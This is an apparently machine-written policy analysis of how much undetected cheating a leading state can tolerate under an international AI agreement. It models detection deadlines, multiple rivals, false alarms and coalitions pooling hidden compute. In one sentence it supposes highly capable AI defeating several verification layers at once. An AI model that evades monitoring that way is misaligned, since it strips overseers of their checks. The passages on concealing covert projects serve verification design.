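# Tolerance of cheating when several states and firms compete for the AI frontier

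## What it means to tolerate undetected cheating by one rival

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would require its members to restrict activities they consider dangerous, such as training models above a certain size or using AI to build its own successors. Verification is how each member checks that the others comply. States negotiating over weapons usually want to be confident that they would catch a cheat, and AI seems to require more confidence than most weapons do, because a state that secretly broke the limits might overtake everyone who kept them. The leader, meaning the state or company with the most capable AI at a given time, can still tolerate some cheating. If a hidden violation would help a rival catch up only slightly, the leader could miss it for months and still be ahead when it found out. A party's tolerance is the largest undetected violation it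 will risk while staying in the agreement.

Much of the writing on such agreements focuses on the United States and China. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a US-Chinese agreement as the test case but warns that a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Rival companies add still more competitors. An allowance for cheating that is safe against one competitor may be too generous against three. But the case of a single rival has to come first, because each added competitor matters only by changing one of the terms in that case.

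### Why some doubt always remains

No treaty is "100% verifiable", as analysts wrote in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* in 2011. They had nuclear missiles in mind, which are large, few and countable. AI is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through how two well-resourced governments might check each other and found several places where a determined cheat could hide:

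- Developers can spread one training run over many sites. Facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres as well as the giant ones.
- The same chips serve permitted and forbidden work. Outside measures such as power consumption probably cannot separate the two when the operator is trying to disguise one as the other.
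- Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, so a limit on the size of training runs loses its grip over time.
- Most of the proposed verification tools need years of further development, and hidden data centres may be hard to find.

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need came soon, using physical inspections in place of immature tools, provided governments wanted it enough. In one of their schemes, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors test the register, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A successful check puts an upper bound on what the operator could have hidden, but somebody still has to decide whether that bound is low enough.

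Better instruments will not steadily reduce doubt about whether a rival is cheating. Inspectors who study how a rival uses its chips also learn how fast it can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratories work. Daley argues that better analysis improves spying as well as detection, so the inspected state releases less data, which brings back the doubt that the new tools should have removed.

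### Why a leader may sign all the same

The alternative to an imperfect agreement is usually no agreement, which leaves the rival free to work openly with every chip it owns. A covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties in breach of the agreement, can use only the chips and staff the rival can conceal. A leader could therefore be less exposed to a cheating rival under an agreement than to an honest competitor without one, as long as restraint sets the leader back no more than concealment sets back the rival.

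In return for tolerating undetected cheating, the leader gets time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) responds to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive for slowing AI within the United States. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks safety probably requires an international deal. If China refused one, Lifland would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback would use up the lead for the sake of safety, so it could last only as long as the lead did.

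Daley describes a more modest bargain, in which both sides keep developing but declare their large training runs so that neither is surprised. Even then, if a big enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring that would weaken it. A government that believes a few months' head start can settle the contest for good will therefore be reluctant to sign. If it does sign, it will tolerate very little cheating, because it thinks it could never win back a lost lead.

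### The two-party condition

Four quantities are enough to state when a leader can afford to miss a violation. The lead is how far ahead the leader is, in months of progress at its normal pace. Part of it is already spoken for. On detecting a violation the leader must confirm the evidence, decide what to do and restart whatever work it had stopped, while the rival carries on. The part of the lead that the leader needs for this response is the reserve. Subtracting the reserve from the lead gives the margin, which is what undetected cheating may use up. The closing rate is the number of months of lead that a cheating rival gains for each month it goes undetected. Cheating by one rival is tolerable if

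closing rate × months undetected ≤ lead − reserve.

In a hypothetical case, a leader is 8 months ahead of its rival and keeps 3 of those months in reserve to respond to cheating, which leaves a margin of 5. The rival starts a covert project that cuts the lead by 0.25 months per month, and the leader finds it after 12 months. The lead has shrunk by 3 months to 5, which covers the reserve with 2 months to spare. At that rate, the project could have run for 20 months before it used up the margin.

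The closing rate depends on how fast both sides are progressing. If the agreement has stopped the leader's research, a covert project running at a quarter of the leader's normal pace gains 0.25 months for each month it runs, as in the example. If the leader may continue at a tenth of its normal pace, the same project gains only 0.15. A rival therefore gains more from each month of cheating under a strict agreement than under a loose one, provided the leader complies.

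Small changes in these assumptions matter a good deal. If the closing rate doubles to 0.5, the rival gains 6 months in the year, which is more than the margin. If the closing rate stays the same but the leader's indecision raises the reserve from 3 months to 6, the margin falls to 2 months, and the covert project uses that up in eight months. Over a ten-year agreement, a project that nobody ever found would gain 30 months even at the original, slow rate, so a margin can allow more time for detection, but detection is still necessary.

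The formula also treats the date of discovery as known, which it never is. Suppose that monitors have a 10 percent chance of finding the project in any given month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. On average they find it after 10 months, well within the 20 that the margin allows, but the project still has about a 12 percent chance of remaining undetected after 20 months. A leader has to decide how much of that risk to accept, as well as how much of its lead it can tolerate losing.

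All of this assumes that the leader will respond to cheating it detects. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed arms treaties because they expected the United States to catch the Soviet Union cheating and then do nothing, lacking either the forces or the will to respond. One of three tests of a verifiable treaty in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) is whether remedies exist that could reverse the damage in time. George Perkovich and James Acton, answering critics of their work on nuclear abolition for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), went further and called enforcement the major challenge, ahead of verification. They seem right to rank enforcement first, because a leader with no usable response has no margin for tolerating cheating, however long its lead.

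### What counts as adequate verification

Cold War negotiators arrived at much the same condition without the arithmetic. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser in the Reagan administration, defined "effective verification" at the hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes his standard. If the other side exceeded the limits in any "militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit. The Congressional Research Service defines the "adequate" verification of the 1970s in almost the same way, and found little practical difference between the two. In terms of the condition above, verification is adequate, to keep the older name, if it detects a violation large enough to exceed the margin, and does so early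 enough to leave the reserve whole.

The standard tolerates a good deal of cheating. Hafemeister, who had worked on treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reviewed the six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that the US government listed in 1993 and judged none of them militarily significant. Soviet crews had briefly parked some missiles outside the boundaries of two sites where they were to destroy them. Soviet officials had also refused for ten days in 1990 to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The two governments resolved these matters and the treaty continued. An extreme case is the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, which had no verification provisions of its own. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, explained that the United States no longer sized its forces by the Russian threat. Even a clear Russian violation would therefore have given it no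 reason to build more.

James Baker, secretary of state in 1992, repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Such patterns matter because small violations can add up. A leader with a 5-month margin could absorb one violation that set it back 2 months, but three would set it back 6 months.

None of this determines how much risk is acceptable. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers and politicians then choose within it. The example is a 1963 dispute over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

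In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three test-ban inspections a year against an American suggestion of 20, according to a chronology in Time. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but would accept no more than two or three. The United States lowered its figure from between 10 and 12 inspections to 10, and then to seven, all within weeks, according to *Towards a Test Ban*, a contemporary account in the Harvard Crimson. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

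The two sides stuck at three and seven inspections a year. Daley reads each number as a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not as a figure that experts had derived from the instruments. The Americans lowered their number quickly, which fits that reading, although the then-new proposals for "black-box" detectors may partly explain the speed. The two sides also still disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. Under a comprehensive ban, three inspections a year might have missed some small underground explosions, but the treaty that the parties signed later that year left underground tests of any size legal.

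Both supporters and opponents of the test ban could draw on real uncertainty about detection. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do and the consequences of being found out. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where some demands for better detection will expose real defects and others will be meant to defeat the agreement. According to the preface to Krass's study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all.

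The two-party condition can be treated the same way. In the invented case, two officials with the same intelligence could reach different conclusions about how long the leader can wait to find a covert project. One who puts the closing rate at 0.25 and the reserve at 3 months gets 20 months, while one who puts them at 0.5 and 4 months gets 8 months.

### How far ahead the United States is now

On 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 29 October, describes a lead of a few months in research and an advantage of about nine to one in computing power. Two weeks later, Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's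 *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and the computing advantage at roughly seven to one. The research group Epoch AI has compared models on an index of capabilities since 2023 and found that the gap averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14.

These estimates agree fairly well for a quantity so hard to measure, but they imply very different margins. The table below combines the published leads with the 3-month reserve and the closing rate of 0.25 from the invented case.

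| Published estimate | Lead (months) | Margin (months) | Longest tolerable time undetected (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smallest gap | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Epoch AI, average gap | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency, upper figure | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Epoch AI, largest gap | 14 | 11 | 44 |

The longest lead is three and a half times the shortest, but the time the leader could safely go without detecting cheating varies by a factor of eleven, because the reserve is subtracted from each lead first. Within the range of ordinary disagreement about the size of the lead, inspectors could have anywhere from one season to several years.

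Measuring cheating by computing power can give yet another answer. With a nine-to-one US lead in chips, if China diverted a tenth of its chips to a covert project, the project would have about 1 percent as many as the United States. A leader who compares only chips might ignore it. This view has some merit, because a state with so large a stock could speed up once it found the violation. Parrack estimates that even the 3.5-fold edge of one leading US laboratory over a Chinese counterpart may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. A leader that could respond more strongly in this way could keep a smaller reserve.

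But if the agreement keeps the leader's own chips off the same research, its advantage in chips does not slow a covert project while the project stays hidden. Some violations also require few chips. Parrack, writing about an American slowdown rather than a treaty, warns that China could take up much or all of the lead overnight by stealing model weights (the files that hold a trained model) or copying algorithmic secrets. In the invented case, a theft worth 6 months would exceed the margin on the day it happened, even though the ratio of chips would not change. Months of lead are the better guide to how long cheating can safely go undetected, while computing power is the better guide to how well the leader could recover afterwards. A leader that set its tolerance by computing power alone would probably set it too high.

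More competitors could alter every term in the condition. A second rival may be closer behind than the first, and may be what arms-race analysts would call a near-peer, a competitor that could catch up through a successful violation before the leader responds. Monitors who have several countries to watch have more chances to miss something. Trailing states may pool their chips and researchers to close the gap faster than any could alone. Secrets may leak between competitors, which would shorten the lead even if nobody has built a hidden data centre. The leader's response may also be weaker if it has to confront one violator while holding others to their promises, in which case the leader would need a larger reserve.

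## Several rivals acting separately

The simplest way to add competitors is to assume that they act independently. Each rival owns its chips, keeps its discoveries to itself and decides alone whether to cheat. Under this assumption, a leader that satisfies the two-party condition against each rival also satisfies it against all of them at once, and its worst possible loss stays the same.

In the earlier invented case, the leader had an 8-month lead and a 3-month reserve. If three rivals each start 8 months behind and run the same covert project for a year, each gains 3 months, and the leader ends the year 5 months ahead of all three. The lead shrinks by 3 months, not 9, because it is measured against each rival separately, and what one rival learns in secret doesn't bring the others closer. This assumes that the 3-month reserve is still enough time to respond when the leader finds three covert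 projects instead of one.

### The rival that sets the limit

Dividing the leader's margin over a rival by that rival's closing rate gives a deadline for detecting its cheating. With several rivals, the leader has to meet the shortest deadline:

longest tolerable time undetected = smallest value of (lead − reserve) ÷ closing rate among the rivals.

Suppose that a second rival is only 5 months behind. The leader must keep 3 of those months in reserve to respond, which leaves a margin of 2. A year of the same cheating gains the rival 3 months, so a leader that found the project after a year would have only 2 months of lead left, too few to respond. It must now detect the cheating within 8 months instead of 20. The table compares these two rivals with two others. All four are invented, and the 3-month reserve is the same for each.

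| Rival | Lead over it (months) | Closing rate | Margin (months) | Deadline for detection (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| Nearer | 5 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| Faster | 8 | 0.75 | 5 | 7 |
| Distant | 24 | 0.25 | 21 | 84 |

The faster rival leaves the leader less time than the nearer one, although it starts 3 months further back. Ranking rivals by how far behind they are can therefore fail to identify the one that leaves the leader the least time.

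*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a two-country pause in AI development. In one case, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge spreading out of the leading country. That source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A second follower, also six months behind, has the leader's computing power and relies wholly on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months, which is less than its six-month lag because computing power has grown since the leader covered the same ground. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that two states with equally good models could need very different amounts of monitoring.

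The rival that sets the limit can also change during an agreement. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips while they pause, and after two years the time the original follower would need to catch up has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, though neither country's AI has visibly changed. If one of several rivals built chips faster than the rest, it could become the one that sets the limit without training a better model.

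Under Gan's condition for a workable agreement, the country hardest to deter determines the minimum level of monitoring needed, and the country less willing to bear the burden of monitoring determines the maximum that both will accept. Gan solves this for two countries only. If the same rule held for more countries acting separately, a new member could narrow this range by raising the minimum or lowering the maximum, but could never widen it. This conclusion holds only if every country is monitored with the same intensity. If inspectors could watch one dangerous rival more closely than the others, the extra burden would be smaller.

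### The chance that at least one rival succeeds

Monitors cannot be certain of meeting the deadline, so the number of rivals matters even if none is nearer or faster than the first.

Let p be the chance that a given rival cheats and escapes detection for long enough to use up the leader's margin over it, during some fixed period such as the life of the agreement. The chance that it does not succeed is 1 − p. If n rivals are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

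1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 percent for each rival, the chance that at least one cheats undetected is 5 percent with one rival, 14 percent with three and 23 percent with five. A leader willing to accept a total risk of 5 percent would therefore need better monitoring of every rival as their number grew. If each rival has a 20 percent chance of cheating, p is 20 percent times the chance that monitors miss a violation. The last column below gives the detection probability that keeps the total at 5 percent.

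| Number of rivals | Total chance of a success if each has a 5% chance | Detection probability needed to hold the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 87% |
| 3 | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 23% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

Raising the required detection rate from 75 to 95 percent means that monitors who could miss one violation in four may now miss only one in twenty. The permitted miss rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rivals. Inspectors must also meet this standard with every rival, which would be hard for a fixed staff spread over more countries.

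A nearer rival also has a higher p, since monitors have less time to find its project. At the 10 percent monthly chance of discovery used earlier, a project has a 12 percent chance of staying hidden for the original rival's 20 months, but a 43 percent chance of staying hidden for the nearer rival's 8. If each rival has a 20 percent chance of cheating, adding a second rival at the original distance raises the total risk from 2.4 percent to 4.8 percent. Putting the second rival 5 months behind instead raises it to 10.8 percent, so in this example the second rival's closeness adds more risk than its presence alone.

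The "at least one" arithmetic can also help inspectors looking for the parts of a single project. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that roughly 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster. If a covert network occupied 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one with 95 percent probability. The sampling formula of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, gives about 5,350 inspections in total for those figures, so a search at 3,000 a year would take about 21 months, close to the original rival's deadline. By the nearer rival's deadline of 8 months, the search would have had only about a two-thirds chance of finding a site.

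When a single project is spread over several sites, each extra site gives inspectors another chance to uncover it. This advantage disappears when the extra sites belong to different countries acting separately, because finding a hidden cluster in one country doesn't show whether another is cheating.

### Whether deterrence removes the problem

The 20 percent chance of cheating is an assumption, and holding it fixed as detection improves is questionable because governments that expect to be caught should cheat less. If monitoring deters all of them, there are no violations to miss and the number of rivals hardly matters.

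Deterrence can work even when detection is poor. In Gan's example, a country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and the open race that follows if the other side catches it in time at 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. If the countries act separately, the same threshold applies whether there is one rival or five. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, cite a similar result from an earlier game-theoretic model of inspections. The inspected parties in that model do not affect each other's payoffs, and adding or removing some of them leaves the best strategy for the rest unchanged.

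But at a 32 percent detection rate, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government might cheat because it misjudges the odds or wants the prize more than Gan's figures assume. If each rival had a 5 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one success would be 3.4 percent with one rival and 16 percent with five. A leader facing one familiar adversary may have grounds for trusting its estimate of what that adversary wants. To rely on deterrence alone against five governments, it would need the same confidence about each of them, and I see little reason to expect that.

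### When rivals are not independent

The formula counts only rivals that could succeed. The distant rival in the first table needs 84 months to use up the leader's margin, so its p is zero in a five-year agreement. The total therefore depends on the number of near-peers, which may be far smaller than the number of signatories. The distant rival would count in a ten-year agreement. It might also count in a shorter one if it stole the leader's best model, since a state gains more from that theft the further behind it started.

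The formula also assumes that each rival's success is independent of the others'. If five rivals each have a 5 percent chance of cheating successfully, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5 percent if they always succeed or fail together, and 25 percent if no two ever succeed together. Independence gives 23 percent, near the top of that range, so a leader that assumes it is more likely to overstate the chance of at least one success than to understate it.

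Treating each rival's chance of evading detection as independent would understate the chance that several succeed at once. For example, all five rivals might use the same monitoring equipment, with a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that lets every violation through. If each rival still has a 20 percent chance of cheating and detection still averages 75 percent overall, the chance of at least one success falls slightly, from 23 to 21 percent, while the chance of three or more rises from about 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. Those cases are still rare, but the leader would then have to confront several covert projects with a reserve meant for one.

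More inspections with the same equipment would not fix this. Even if they caught every violation when the equipment worked, the flaw would leave a 6.7 percent chance that at least one of the five rivals succeeded, which is above the leader's 5 percent limit. With one rival, the chance would be only 2 percent. A leader with several rivals therefore has more reason to pay for a second, unrelated method of detection.

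Rivals may find the same weakness even if no equipment fails. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a sensible cheat will avoid the check most likely to catch it and exploit the one least likely to, so a verification system detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. Several governments studying the same system will probably choose the same part. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. With separate layers, a bug in a chip would not stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation. But the layers may not stay separate. Scher and Thiergart count the new threats posed by highly capable AI among the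 core difficulties of verification, and an AI able to defeat several layers together would again give rivals a shared weakness to exploit.

Cheating by one rival may also make the others more willing to try it. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, model a large population whose members copy those who seem to be doing better. Violations spread when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, and otherwise compliance spreads. The model fits a handful of governments poorly, and rivals can copy a violation only if they know about it, though their spies may learn of a covert project that the official monitors have missed.

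Suppose there are two rivals, cheating is detected 75 percent of the time, and the second rival's chance of cheating doubles from 20 to 40 percent if the first one cheats. The chance that at least one succeeds rises only from 9.8 to 10.5 percent, but the chance that both succeed doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Open withdrawal from the agreement, which requires no concealment, may be a more damaging reaction to a rival's cheating.

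### False alarms add up too

Monitors can also accuse a party that has done nothing wrong. If each party has a 2 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, five parties will set off at least one in about 10 percent of years. Over a ten-year agreement, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent with five parties, compared with 18 percent for a single party.

Even 2 percent a year may be optimistic. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability of each of its statistical tests at a small value, such as 1 percent, to limit the number of false leads it has to investigate. At that rate, a fully compliant party that underwent 100 independent tests a year would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least one.

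American officials dealt with a false alarm of this kind in 1997. On 16 August a small tremor occurred under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, CIA analysts at first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, and Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, thought the evidence against a nuclear test was straightforward, because the tremor came from under the seabed, where a secret test was not credible, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

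Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the CIA ruled out a nuclear explosion only in early November, and even then had not decided whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. This was partly bad luck, because the nearest monitoring station was out of action that day. An expert panel thought that Russia had probably been carrying out weapons-related tests on the island that month, but that these were almost certainly unconnected with the tremor. Richards and Kim blamed the US government's handling of the evidence more than the instruments, and expected "many more" such problem events.

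### Why a stricter threshold can make matters worse

The obvious way to reach 95 percent detection is to raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Every measurement contains some random error, so monitors must decide how far a reading can differ from a party's declaration before they treat it as suspicious. The IAEA typically sets this threshold at two or three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual size of the error). Lowering the threshold from three to two raises the false alarm rate from 0.3 to 4.6 percent per test. For a violation that shifts the reading by three standard deviations, it also raises the detection probability from 50 to 84 percent.

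The table below shows what this would mean for the detection standards calculated earlier. It assumes that each rival is tested once a year, that errors are normally distributed, and that a violation shifts the reading by three standard deviations.

| Number of rivals | Detection probability needed | False alarms per rival per year | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
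| 1 | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% | 61% |

Adding rivals gives monitors more parties to accuse falsely. It also leads the leader to demand that monitors miss less cheating, which makes them more likely to accuse each rival falsely. With five rivals, monitors would wrongly accuse at least one in most years. Gan's model leaves this problem out by assuming that every finding is true, though Gan acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder.

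Looking for smaller violations also produces more false leads. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* treats data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts as easy to spot by satellite. Inspectors looking for 16-chip clusters would have to consider the 235,000 possible American hosts, nearly all of them innocent. A screening method that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would still produce more than 20 false leads. It is unclear how small a site inspectors could reliably find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that they could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and acknowledges that deliberate concealment needs more study.

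Greater precision avoids the trade-off. If monitors halved the measurement error in the example, they could reach 95 percent detection with almost no false alarms. Taking four times as many readings would halve the error if it were purely random, but would not reduce a systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated meter that is wrong by the same amount every time.

Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors respond to a first alarm by asking for clarification, then move to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks if doubts remain. If such follow-up cleared nine out of ten innocent parties, the 61 percent in the table would fall to about 8 percent, though any guilty party cleared by mistake would count as a miss. Follow-up also takes time. The CIA needed about eleven weeks to rule out a nuclear explosion in 1997, and a delay that long would use up almost a third of the 8 months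 that the leader has to detect cheating by its nearer rival.

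## Trailing states that pool their work

If some rivals pool their work, the leader has fewer competitors to watch, but the merged project is stronger than any member was alone. It may progress faster, which raises the closing rate. It can also start from the best model any member has, which shortens the lead.

By pooling their work, trailing states can shrink the leader's margin for tolerating cheating without breaking any rule. A leader that is 8 months ahead and keeps 3 months in reserve has a margin of 5 months. If two trailing states openly merged their laboratories and cut the lead to 6 months, the margin would fall to 3.

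### What states can pool

Two states with 100,000 chips each can pool all 200,000, either by linking them for one training run or by dividing up a list of experiments. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a joint project by countries other than the United States and China. They expect computing spread across borders to work, though concentrated sites would keep some performance advantage. Dividing up the experiments is easier to keep secret, because linking the chips creates heavy traffic between data centres in different countries, which is another sign monitors could notice.

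Coalition members can combine their energy supplies too, although a power station helps only the chips it can supply. A coalition will probably run short of chips before power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that power capacity for a centralised American project would cost about $8 billion, and that chips would be the tighter constraint for some time. Speed of construction may also matter more than cheap electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

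The gain from pooling researchers is harder to estimate. Two teams working apart often make the same discovery twice. Merging them avoids this duplication, but a larger team is harder to manage and has more to disagree about. Prominent scientists are also difficult to move in secret, because their colleagues notice when they stop publishing.

Pooled data is mostly duplicates, since everyone can already copy the public internet. Abecassis and colleagues point to one exception: members could share the cost of the cleaning and expert labelling that companies pay for privately.

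Algorithms and finished models are different, because copying does not use them up. Every member can benefit fully from the best one, while a second, worse model adds little. They are also the easiest things to share in secret, because a model is a set of files and one researcher can explain an algorithm to another in an afternoon. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory short of computing power to catch up: improving its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, replicating the leaders' innovations, and using the leaders' models, for example by training on text they generate. Only one member of a coalition needs to succeed at any of these.

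### How much faster a merged project would work

More computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, partly because some experiments cannot start until others have finished. The estimate from Parrack mentioned earlier, that 3.5 times the computing power gives about 1.9 times the research speed, can be turned into a rule. If speed is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent, the exponent is

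log 1.9 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

If this figure is rounded to one half, research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Two equal projects that merged would therefore move about 1.4 times as fast as one, three about 1.7 times as fast, and four about twice as fast. In the earlier hypothetical case, a covert project that gains 0.25 months of lead per month takes 20 months to use up a 5-month margin. Two such projects would take 14 months if they merged, and four would take 10, provided the leader's research had stopped and the merger caused no delay.

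The exponent rests on a single rough estimate. Larsen and Dean (2026) offer a partial check in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that capping AI capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Their example company starts at 64 percent, so under the square-root rule the cap would roughly halve its research speed. That would cause a one-year delay if the explosion were otherwise about a year away. If it were further off, the same delay would imply a smaller exponent, so their estimate is compatible with an exponent of one half but cannot confirm it.

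Parrack's estimate also compares equally capable projects, but those of trailing states may be less capable. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. If better models speed up research that much, a coalition working with older ones will progress more slowly than one would expect from its chips.

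For small projects, the square-root rule may fail in a different way, by understating what they gain from pooling. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country's total computing power matters less than whether it can concentrate enough in one laboratory. CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A project below the necessary size might make little progress alone but a great deal after a merger. However, a coalition with enough chips for the training run might still have too few to try as many approaches as the leader. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models.

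### Three hidden projects that merge

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and make all AI research public. It includes a hidden project with the computing power of roughly 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world total at the start of 2029 is equivalent to about 200 million H100s, and about half of that is used for AI research. The scenario considers only one hidden project of this size, and this report adds the merger of three such projects.

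One hidden project has 0.5 percent of the computing power in open research. At equal capability, speed scales with the square root of computing power, so the hidden project moves at about 7 percent of the speed of the open projects. Three merged projects have 1.5 percent of the computing power and move at about 12 percent of that speed. Equal capability is a fair assumption here because public research lets dozens of companies catch up. Public research also means that coalition members have few algorithms to share that the others lack.

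Parrack's estimate covers a 3.5-fold difference in computing power, and this case extrapolates it to a 200-fold difference. The next table shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

| Exponent | Speed of one hidden project | Speed of three merged | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12% | 19% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 7% | 12% | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 4% | 8% | 1.9 times |

The gain from merging changes little, but the speed of a single project varies almost threefold, so a leader can be more confident about how much a merger would help than about how dangerous the hidden projects were before it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members of the team had different intuitions about *AI 2040*'s modelling of hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

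Whether the rise from 7 to 12 percent matters depends mainly on how fast the agreement lets the leader work. The table below shows how long a hidden project needs to gain 5 months on a leader whose normal pace is the same as the open projects'.

| Leader's pace under the agreement | One hidden project | Three merged |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 71 months | 41 months |
| 5% of normal | 20 years | 69 months |
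| 10% of normal | Never | 19 years |
| 15% of normal | Never | Never |

If the leader keeps working at 15 percent or more of its normal pace, even the merged project falls further behind. If the leader has stopped, merging brings the date forward by two and a half years. That makes no difference if monitors would find either project within three years, but it matters a great deal if they might need five.

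In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project similarly says that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give little advantage while open development continued, but might give one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. During a long halt, the project could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold. A critic replied that such chips probably fail after about five years of use. If so, a single project that needed 71 months would wear out its chips before it succeeded, whereas a merged one could finish in time.

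*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), an explanation of the Plan A scenario by one of its contributors, reports that a state hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that time depended only on research speed, three such states would cut ten years to about six by merging their hidden projects.

Three projects of this size would be hard to assemble outside the two largest powers. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the six members of the G7 other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. If the six kept the same share of a total stock of 200 million, they would have about 11 million. Hiding 1.5 million would mean concealing 13 percent of their stock, far more than the 1.5 percent a state conceals in the Astral Codex Ten example.

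### One member's model and another's chips

Pooling can be much more dangerous when the members have different strengths, such as when one is closer to the leader and another is catching up faster. Of two invented rivals from the previous section, the nearer one was 5 months behind the leader. The faster one was 8 months behind but gained three times as much each month, which gave the leader about 7 months to detect its cheating.

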